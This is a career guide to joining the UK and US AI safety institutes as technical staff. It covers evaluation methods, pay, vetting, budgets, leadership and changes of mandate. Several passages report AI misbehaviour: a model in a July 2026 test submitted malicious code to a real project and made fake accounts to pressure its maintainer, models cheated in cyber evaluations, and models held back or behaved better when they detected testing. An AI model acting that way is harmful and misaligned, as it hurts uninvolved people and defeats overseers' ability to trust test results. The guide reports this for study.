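# Joining a national AI safety institute as technical staff

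## What national AI safety institutes do and whom they hire

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. The United Kingdom opened the first one in November 2023, and the United States soon set up a counterpart inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the US centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries.

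The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute in November 2023 at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

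*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives the government's reasons for creating the institute. The companies that built the strongest models did most of the testing themselves, without a common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Ministers also wanted to understand the technology before they regulated it. Finally, the paper argues that some tests touch on national security and need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. This last reason explains why the testers should be civil servants, which the first two don't quite do, since a university or a charity could check a company's claims too.

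Evaluation was one of three founding functions, along with basic safety research and sharing information among companies, governments and academics, so a recruit may never work with an unreleased model. The AI Security Institute, which says it has more than 100 technical staff, also works on how to make models behave as intended, how to oversee them when they do not, and how society might cope with the disruption from wide adoption.

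### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. It has no pass mark. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, stated that it did not aim to designate any system as safe.

The cheapest tests are sets of questions marked automatically. In an early example, staff put 101 microbiology questions to successive language models, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a multi-step task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must break into a practice computer system and find a hidden string. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or defeat its safeguards. Uplift studies, which take the longest, measure whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet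 search.

These methods support claims of very different strength. Before the Bletchley summit, the institute worked with the security firm Trail of Bits on whether language models help novices carry out cyberattacks. Experts divided an attack into tasks and scored the models on each, and the conclusion was that models might help with a limited number of them. But nobody measured how novices did without a model, so the finding rested on expert judgement. Much of the skill in the job is noticing gaps like this before a minister hears the result.

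### One evaluation, step by step

The fullest public account of the process is the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). It describes a pilot, and some details will have changed since, but the order of work is clear enough to follow.

Testing begins with access to a model. Technical staff judge which models are worth requesting, using rough guides such as the amount of computing power used to train them. Beyond the product the public will see, they want a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, permission to train the model further, and conversations with the developer's own testers. The developer decides how much of this to provide.

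Staff do most of the design work before the model arrives, because release may be only weeks away by then, leaving no time to do it properly. They write and review the experiments, draft the report with the headline claims they expect to make, and get approval for all of it before they connect the model. Technical judgement matters most at this stage. The designers start from a pathway to harm, such as an attack on a power grid, and choose tasks that represent steps along it. They use these tasks as proxies because they cannot test the harm itself, and someone who knows the field has to show that the proxies track the real harm. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts have to read as if an inexperienced person wrote them.

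Then staff run the model, in tiers:

| Tier | What staff do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Hand-tuned prompting, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks |

A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next. Staff also decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, through better prompts, extra tools or further training, but they have no method for knowing when they have reached the limit of what it can do. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that raising the usual caps on computing changed both the measured capability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. Running the tests also carries risks. During a cyber evaluation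 that year that was meant to be routine, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and the institute afterwards tightened the security of its test environment.

Checking the results is harder than it was in 2024. Human experts still have to calibrate the automatic graders, and a score still means little without a baseline from people or earlier models. In July 2026 the institute also reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model may score high because it found a shortcut, or low because it recognised the test and held back. A researcher or engineer therefore has to examine the record of what the model did and decide how far to trust the score.

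The team then reports to the developer, before release if the testing window allows, and briefs officials. Staff have to show the developer enough of the method for it to trust the findings, without revealing the whole test. They also have to explain heavily caveated results so that non-specialist officials can act on them, without dropping the caveats.

Technical staff have the least control over publication, the last stage of the work. The institute publishes only some of its results and withholds commercially confidential or security-sensitive material, so the developer and the security services have a stake in what appears. A researcher can write the paper and argue for its release, but is unlikely to make the final decision.

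### Access by consent

Neither institute can block a release or make a company hand over a model. DSIT's founding paper ruled out a regulatory role and any responsibility for release decisions. Three years later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, listed the lack of powers over model access and deployment among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one.

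The weakness showed in September 2026, when the White House asked AI companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount. Ministers have so far accepted the risk. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for mandatory testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that Britain, acting alone, might lose access to technology built elsewhere. That is a serious objection for a country whose institute depends mostly on American companies, though the September episode suggests that goodwill offers only limited protection against losing access.

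The US centre is backed by a larger state but has no more formal power. Its mandate, set out on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, provides for voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* explains that the order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, but suggests that refusing could harm developers enough to make participation close to compulsory in practice.

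This means that technical staff rely on persuasion to get their findings acted on, and that the institute needs the continued goodwill of the companies it examines. UK AISI has tried to make itself useful to them. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists two purposes for its safeguards work, helping developers strengthen their systems and informing governments. Companies have a reason to keep giving access to testers who find their vulnerabilities, but less reason to welcome a finding that would delay a launch.

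In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It is part of the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to demand documents and access to a model, require a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A technical specialist there may gather evidence for an enforcement case. Japan's AI Safety Institute has a more advisory role. It opened in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, as a hub linking ministries and agencies, and its early output included voluntary guides for companies on evaluation and red teaming. This kind of work involves more coordination and writing than experiments.

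### The technical jobs

Research scientists decide what to test and interpret the results, while research engineers build the systems needed for the tests. In its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, which closed in June 2026, the AI Security Institute treated the two roles as ends of a spectrum and asked applicants which way they leaned. The post was in the Model Transparency team, which studies whether evaluations stay reliable as models learn to detect them or to obscure their own reasoning.

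The institute asked scientists for hands-on research with large language models, working code in a machine-learning framework such as PyTorch or in Inspect (the institute's own open-source testing software), and the ability to find flaws in other people's safety claims. Engineers needed production-quality Python and experience running language models at scale. Both needed a record of relevant work, which could include blog posts as well as papers. Both also had to be able to supervise the AI agents that now do part of the daily work and verify what they produce.

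The US centre combines the two roles under the title Member of Technical Staff. An advertisement for its Frontier Assessment team, issued under the centre's previous name, CAISI, lists the duties as building evaluations and the software to run them, tracking international competition in AI, and briefing officials. Applicants for the lower of the two grades need a year of specialised experience in machine learning or software engineering at a set federal level. The higher grade also requires experience of leading technical teams. Education cannot substitute for that experience. Applicants must also show evidence of four general competencies, including customer service and oral communication, which a researcher used to academic applications might not think to put in a two-page résumé.

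Specialists in cyber security, chemistry and biology know how an attack or an experiment works in practice and where beginners get stuck, which machine-learning researchers usually don't. They map the pathways to harm, write the marking schemes and do much of the red teaming. Some also do their own research. In October 2026, for example, UK AISI's chemical and biological team published a study of whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialised biological tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection than it seems to.

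Standards authors turn testing experience into guidance for other people. The US centre, which is part of the standards agency NIST, offers more of this work. For example, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft, open for public comment, on measuring how much AI improves people's performance at a task ("SI", for super intelligence, is the centre's current term for AI). The job suits someone who can write precisely and patiently work through many rounds of comments. The guidance is voluntary, so its influence comes slowly and depends on companies and other testers choosing to adopt it.

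### Tests for influence and mission drift

Claims that an institute matters, or that it no longer serves its purpose, are hard to check. Showing that an institute has influence requires identifying a finding, the person or organisation that received it, and a decision that changed as a result. Access to important people establishes only the second of these.

At the end of November 2026, UK AISI's directors set out the growing risks of AI to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. On 30 November, Burnham asked for the letter to be published, announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair,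 and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency.

There was a finding, a recipient and a decision, and the institute probably contributed to that decision, but how much is unknown. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also records that Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and that a cyberattack, apparently with help from AI, had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions. Reynolds refused mandatory testing a week later, which shows a limit to what the institute had changed. When a tester reports a flaw in a safeguard and the developer repairs it before release, that can be better evidence of influence than a speech.

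Mission drift means a change in what an institute works on. A new name doesn't show whether this has happened. Some change is healthy in a field that moves this fast, and DSIT expected in its founding paper that the institute would adjust its activities. The institute's written mandate, teams and published output help to distinguish adjustment from drift. The mandate shows what the government now wants. The teams show where the people and money went, since a topic can stay in the mandate long after its last researcher has left. Published output shows what the teams finished, and both institutes list theirs online, so anyone can compare one year with another.

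Who can stop publication also affects how to interpret what an institute publishes. If a subject disappears from an institute's public work, the institute may have dropped it or may be continuing it in private for officials and developers. An applicant can ask at interview who signs off a paper, on what grounds that person can refuse, and when they last did.

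## Working at the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI competes with AI companies for staff and pays less than they do, so it adds a large allowance to civil service salaries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government.

### Pay and contracts

The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* advertisement, which closed on 6 September 2026, lists the full pay scale. The last column below shows the employer's pension contribution, calculated as 28.97% of base salary.

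| Level | Total salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

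The allowance makes up between two-fifths and half of the total, and on these terms the employer pays no pension contribution on it. This matters because the Civil Service pension is a defined-benefit scheme, which bases retirement income on pensionable earnings. Promotion from level 6 to level 7 raises the allowance but not the pension contribution.

The AI Security Institute's earlier advertisement, *Research Scientist, AISI* (April 2026), makes this less clear. It offered levels 4 to 6, at £85,000 to £135,000, and gave an example in which the department contributes £24,624 on a salary of £85,000. That is 28.97% of the full salary, whereas 28.97% of the base alone would have been about £12,300. The September wording is more explicit and probably correct, but a recruit should get the pensionable figure in writing before comparing offers.

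Base pay also rose between the two advertisements, while total salaries stayed the same. At level 4, base pay went from £42,495 to £47,355, which made nearly £5,000 more of the salary pensionable. In the April round, the institute expected new entrants to start at the bottom of their pay band, so an applicant had more to gain from arguing for a higher level than for a higher salary within the same level.

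Neither advertisement gives a contract length or explains whether the institute can later reduce the allowance. The place to check is the department's terms and conditions, which were attached to the April advertisement. Candidates have good reason to ask about the allowance, since a level 5 recruit on £105,000 would get £61,620 without it. Civil servants can also join on loan, after agreeing with both departments what grade they will return to. Secondees may get different benefits.

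For the September post, staff had to work at least nine days a fortnight and spend at least three days a week in the London office. Some people can work from government offices in Birmingham, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh, Salford or Bristol instead. Annual leave starts at 25 days plus public holidays, and staff get five more days for learning and development.

### Who can apply, and how

Clearance rules can exclude applicants before their skills are considered. For the September post, the AI Security Institute required Security Check clearance, which normally needs five years' residence in the UK, and then Developed Vetting, a deeper check that typically needs around ten. The institute sponsors recruits through the process, so they don't need clearance in advance, but they must keep it to stay in the job.

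The April post was a general research role and required much lighter vetting: a criminal record check and the baseline check for people who work with government assets. Someone who has lived in Britain for three years might therefore be eligible for one research scientist post and have little chance at another.

Nationality rules also varied. The April round was broadly open to British and Irish nationals, Commonwealth nationals with the right to work in the UK, and several groups of European and Turkish nationals with qualifying status. A US citizen with no other status did not qualify. The department holds a licence to sponsor visas but could not use it for that round. In September the institute told applicants that it might be able to offer roles to people of any nationality. But it still wanted someone based in the UK, and the ten-year residence norm would rule out most recent arrivals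 regardless of nationality.

The September selection process had six stages. Applicants sent a CV and short written answers, then had a light screening interview. A take-home test followed, and a specialist from the institute discussed it with the candidate in a technical interview. The last two stages were a behavioural interview about communication and judgement, and half an hour with senior leaders. Staff reviewed applications as they arrived, which favoured early applicants. The April process looked more like ordinary civil service recruitment, with a CV and a personal statement marked against published criteria. Candidates who narrowly missed the standard could receive an offer at a lower grade, and the department kept a reserve list for 12 months.

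### Size and budget

In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) said the institute had just over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the 2025 settlement gave the institute £240 million of the £2 billion set aside for AI. Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, so the institute's share averages £60 million a year.

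In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million to the institute's funding, a 50% increase. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) assigns the money to testing, research and the development of technical standards, but does not specify over how many years the institute will receive it. The £500 million that the Prime Minister's Office quoted a month later is a broader figure that also covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

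The institute is secure for a public research body. It opened under Sunak, got its long funding settlement under the Labour government that followed and received more money from Burnham's, so its funding has survived changes of party and prime minister. But it is a directorate of a government department, with no separate legal existence to protect it. The settlement runs past the next general election, due by August 2029, and a new government could reopen it.

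The extra money should mean more posts. The institute's chemical and biological team told applicants in September that it would "hugely scale" its evaluations and research over the following year. Biologists will also have another public employer to consider, because the same Treasury package includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats.

### What the November letter changed

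The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, advised the prime minister in a letter dated 29 November 2026. Such advice normally stays private, but this letter is public, so readers can compare the advice with what the government did next.

The directors drew on the institute's own measurements. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still. The directors also warned that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, which had brought systems that improve themselves without human involvement much closer. They wrote that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, but said they "remain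 highly uncertain" about this. Technical teams' caveats are often lost before they reach a politician's speech, but The Straits Times reported that Burnham read this one out when he quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, a committee of senior MPs.

Much of the policy around the letter was already under way:

- Burnham had acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI in the Commons in September, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.
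- The government had an AI Taskforce by the same month.
- International calls for control had begun too. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, was responding on 28 September to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier models.
- The Treasury had funded the institute's work on technical standards in October.
- The cyber security bill that Burnham promised to pass had been before Parliament for a year.

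His calls to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also came first, a day before the date on the letter.

On 30 November, alongside the Cabinet committee, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, with four guardrails. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends. He also gave the institute the job of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries.

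Of the day's events, only the letter's publication certainly depended on the letter. A Cabinet committee and a named international agreement are unlikely to have been devised overnight. The letter probably put into writing what the institute had been telling the prime minister for some time, and gave him a text he could quote. The Prime Minister's Office attributes his view to conversations with the institute and the leaders of AI companies "over recent days". A researcher whose measurements went into the letter could fairly claim to have supplied part of the evidence for a change in the government's priorities, but it would be a stretch to say that the committee exists because of those measurements.

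It is similarly hard to tell how much the institute's work influenced the open letter that ministers wrote in April 2026 to warn business leaders about AI-driven attacks. The institute had found that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) connects this finding to the letter, but also notes that the ministers wrote after an announcement about what the new models could do. The institute's tests gave the warning independent support, but ministers might well have sent the letter without them.

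The most certain effect of the November announcements on technical staff is more work on standards. The guardrail on independent checks would also make evaluations a more established part of international policy, although ministers have declined to make testing compulsory in the UK.

### What the 2025 renaming changed

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, presented this as a sharper focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime. The announcement ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's scope, because in the 2023 founding paper DSIT had listed biased advice and the promotion of skewed or radical views among the harms that AI can cause.

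Many AI safety researchers would worry more about losing a different subject, the risk that people lose control of advanced systems. Kyle still raised it in *Letter AI Security Institute*, written to Parliament about the new name, and cited the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore this.

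The institute's later work supports what he said. The AI Security Institute's research agenda still lists risks from autonomous systems alongside cyber, chemical, biological and criminal threats. Its research areas include alignment (whether systems behave as intended), control (how to oversee them if they don't) and autonomy, and it is raising more than £15 million in grants for outside research on solutions. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, staff measured how well models performed simplified versions of AI research and of copying themselves between computers. The House of Lords Library quoted the report's finding that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control "are improving". Loss of control was also central to the warning in the directors' 2026 letter to Burnham.

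None of this shows how many people work on each subject, so the balance between them may have shifted. But researchers can still study loss of control at the institute. The outlook is worse for someone who studies bias, which the institute doesn't include in its examples of research areas. Some related work on AI and society continues. In June 2026, for instance, the institute released RealityTest, a benchmark in five languages that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when a user asks.

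The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, raised another objection in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. It saw the UK institute's new partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, as a sign that the government was turning its attention to using frontier AI in defence and national security, where the models' own vulnerabilities could threaten security.

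The closer ties that AI Now expected have at least partly developed. The Star reported that by May 2026 the institute was working with Britain's national security agencies to prepare for emerging threats. Its chemical and biological team now plans to engage more deeply with the security services than ever. Some of the institute's subjects could hardly be studied without those agencies, and working with them isn't evidence that it helps to deploy AI in weapons. But the ties affect what a researcher can publish. The institute offers opportunities to publish and collaborate externally, but it keeps sensitive results and some of its research objectives private. People who need a public record for their next job should ask how much a particular team publishes, since a biologist with Developed Vetting may have much less to show than a colleague who builds open-source tools.

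### The July 2026 test

A cyber evaluation in July 2026 led to a loss-of-control incident. According to the institute's account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports that no harm resulted. Eastern Eye described systems in recent institute tests that attempted cyberattacks, invented identities and hid their actions without instructions to do so.

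The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had acted this way. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often judged, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use.

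Anthropic adds in its account of the incident that the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Testers have good reasons for both choices, since some tasks need a realistic network and a model that refuses every request reveals little about what it can do. But without the developer's safeguards, only the tester's containment protects outsiders. In this incident, the software project's maintainer was an outsider who had never agreed to take part in an experiment.

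Staff who run such tests therefore have a responsibility that most machine-learning researchers never face. They have to decide which outside systems a model can reach, who monitors it and when to stop it. If containment fails, they have to find out what the model did to people outside the institute and explain it to them, to the developer and eventually to the public. The institute deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing account of its own failure. A candidate for a post that involves AI agents could ask who now has the authority to halt a run, and whether that person is on duty when long runs finish.

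### Leadership and Parliament

The institute's leadership has changed while the government's demands on it have grown. De Zoete and Burnikell now hold the post of director, which Oliver Ilott held when the institute opened. Jade Leung stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026, leaving the technical side without a full-time head. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason, and nothing suggests a dispute over policy. Leung stayed on as vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

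Leung had also been the prime minister's adviser on AI, so she gave the institute's researchers a direct link to Downing Street. The institute had listed working with the adviser as one of the attractions of the post it advertised until 6 September. Less than three weeks later, the government announced that she was leaving the role and that it would name a successor "in due course". The November letter shows that the institute could still reach the prime minister without her in that job, but applicants can lose access that depends on one person before they start work.

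Relations with Parliament have been less smooth. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. On 7 September the committee's chair complained to de Zoete that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date the institute then offered fell in a recess, when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He wrote that this was not how public institutions were expected to treat Parliament. The delay may have been just poor administration at a busy time, but it matters because the institute has no statute setting out its duties, and such hearings are one of the few ways for anyone outside government to question its work. Senior technical staff should expect to help prepare for them.

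Byrne sent a copy to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, addressing him at both the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. At the end of November the institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT. A change of minister can also alter a department's aims. DSIT rewrote its priority outcomes in December 2025, after a new secretary of state arrived. The department reported the institute's work under "technology you can trust", whose only key indicator was the share of adults who encounter harmful content online. Recruits should find out which department will employ them, because its ministers will set the institute's priorities and its officials will control the budget for the technical allowance.

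## Working at the US centre, renamed twice since 2025

Technical staff at the US centre do much the same testing as their British counterparts, but with less money and more frequent changes of leadership. They are federal employees on NIST's terms, which offer newcomers little job security.

### Pay and contracts

CAISI advertised its technical posts in 2026 at ZP-IV and ZP-V, two senior bands of NIST's own pay system. NIST links pay to performance within each band. The experience CAISI asked for suggests that ZP-IV corresponds to grades GS-13 and GS-14 on the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, and ZP-V to GS-15. The dollar figures below are estimates based on the 2026 rates for those grades.

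| Band | Equivalent grades | Washington | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZP-IV | GS-13 and GS-14 | about $122,000–$187,000 | about $133,000–$197,000 |
| ZP-V | GS-15 | about $169,000–$197,000 | about $185,000–$197,000 |

The $197,000 limit is a federal pay cap, so in San Francisco promotion to the higher band may bring little or no extra money. NIST decides where in the band a recruit starts. The notice for a particular vacancy overrides these estimates.

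NIST can extend the appointments for up to four years without a new competition, as is usual for fixed-term federal jobs. A recruit should find out how long the first term is and not count on a permanent post afterwards.

New staff may also have to serve a one-year trial period, after which they lose their jobs unless an official certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Officials can consider the agency's needs and goals as well as the person's performance, so someone who does good work could still lose the job if priorities change. Candidates may want to ask who would sign the certification, especially while the centre has no permanent director.

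The posts fall outside any union bargaining unit. Recruits must pass a drug test and file a confidential statement of their financial interests within 30 days of starting, then again every year. Anyone who holds shares or options in an AI company should ask about conflicts of interest before accepting.

### How the centre hires

CAISI advertised these jobs under direct-hire authority, which lets a federal agency skip the usual ranking of applicants when it has a severe shortage of candidates. Human resources staff check who meets the minimum requirements and send all of those applications to the hiring official. Veterans get no preference. NIST may fill further posts from the same pool or pass applications to other managers. The application includes four optional, unscored written questions, but applicants must certify that they wrote any answers without help from a consultant or an AI model.

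The experience CAISI wants varies by specialism. For a post testing biological AI models, its examples included numerous relevant publications for the lower band and having written a widely used benchmark or model for the higher band. The general notice doesn't mention publications, so it suits engineers without an academic record better.

Federal civil service jobs are normally open only to US citizens and nationals. Men born after 1959 must also have registered with Selective Service, the register for a possible military draft. In December 2025, CAISI invited people to express interest in two other routes, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. Guest researchers usually stay on another employer's payroll, so that route could suit an academic who wants to keep their post, and possibly some noncitizens. But a guest may not get the same access to unreleased models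 as an employee, and should ask about access before agreeing to join.

The centre has offices in Washington and in downtown San Francisco, close to several of the companies whose models it tests.

### Budget and headcount

The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November. That ratio fits the UK institute's original settlement of £60 million a year, so the gap has probably widened since the Treasury added money in October.

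Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in mid-2026, gives a higher figure of about $15 million for the year. That includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The loan helps for now, but the centre can't rely on it for salaries after the two years end.

Transformer also reported that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as the US centre. If the comparison is with the UK's 100 or so technical staff, the US centre has roughly 30 people. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre 17 tasks, from security research to tracking foreign competitors. A recruit can expect broad responsibilities early on and little backup when a colleague leaves.

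The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee debated in June 2026, would write the centre's role into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. An authorisation only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations bill. Without a statute, an administration can redefine the centre's duties by itself, as has happened in the last two years.

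### Changes at the top since 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. The same month, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to 500 employees who were still on probation. The institute was especially exposed because it was only a year old and had many recent recruits. NIST dismissed far fewer people in the end, but the trial period still matters because the newest staff are the easiest to remove when a government wants to cut jobs quickly.

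In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre stayed in NIST and continued to test models, but under a new mandate.

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director and lost the job after four days, when the White House intervened. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. A previous employer can evidently count against someone in a senior post, but there is no sign that officials apply the same test to technical recruits, many of whom will have worked for an AI company.

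Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July, after about three months. By November the centre still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was also its acting director.

The second renaming came in the autumn, after Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). The centre's new name follows that wording. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence*, which dates from 2017, already used the new term when staff last edited it on 30 September 2026, and Reuters was using the name CAISSI by 12 October. Unlike the first renaming, this one seems to have been part of a change of vocabulary across government, with no particular bearing on the centre's work.

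Technical work was much steadier than the leadership, at least until the summer. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had since the Biden administration. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety. In November ABC News reported departures, but it is unclear how many were technical staff. A change of director hurts even researchers whose projects survive it, because a new or acting leader has less standing to defend the budget or argue for publishing an awkward result.

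### How the mission has changed

The original centre, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, described its job in terms of safety. In its *Guidelines* (2024), it committed to publishing guidelines and "safety mechanisms" for the responsible design, use and governance of advanced AI. In its main draft guide, it advised developers on how to manage the risk that people would deliberately misuse their models.

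The current mandate, which NIST publishes on the centre's page, covers a narrower range of risks than before and gives national interests a larger role. Staff must concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks. They also assess foreign AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' models and follow international competition. The centre must also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and help ensure that the US dominates international standards.

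The centre's purpose has changed to include defending AI companies from foreign regulators. Technical staff may find that officials use their findings to argue against another country's safety rules, including rules the staff support. The centre is also the AI industry's main point of contact in government, and this role is in tension with testing the industry's products, though the old institute depended on companies' goodwill too.

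The daily work has changed less than the mandate. Misuse was a central concern from the start, and the centre still tests for cyber and biological risks. The word "demonstrable" in the mandate is a bigger problem for someone who wants to study loss of control, because much of that research concerns behaviour that might appear in future systems. But the centre's research blog still covers a related topic, how AI agents cheat in evaluations, which anyone studying deceptive behaviour also needs to understand.

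The centre has also done more work on incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation given in May, argues for adding AI failures to the government's existing emergency response plans. The centre has since published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, the stage at which the UK institute's July test went wrong.

Methods research has also continued. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to making test results valid and reproducible. Other publications covered statistics for evaluations and monitoring AI systems after release. The centre also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI before agencies use it. Since the government is the customer, this work gives testers more direct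 influence on decisions than voluntary guidance does.

The centre's work has changed most clearly in its public writing, which has shifted from American models to Chinese ones. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published results from joint tests they had run on American models before release. The 2026 model assessments on NIST's list all cover Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Staff still test American models, but the public sees much less of that work.

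### Joint work with the UK

The fullest recent example of cooperation is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The two institutes published their findings a week later, before the planned release of the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it on their own computers. Safeguards are of little use once the weights are released, because users can remove them.

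One test used 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model had to build a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

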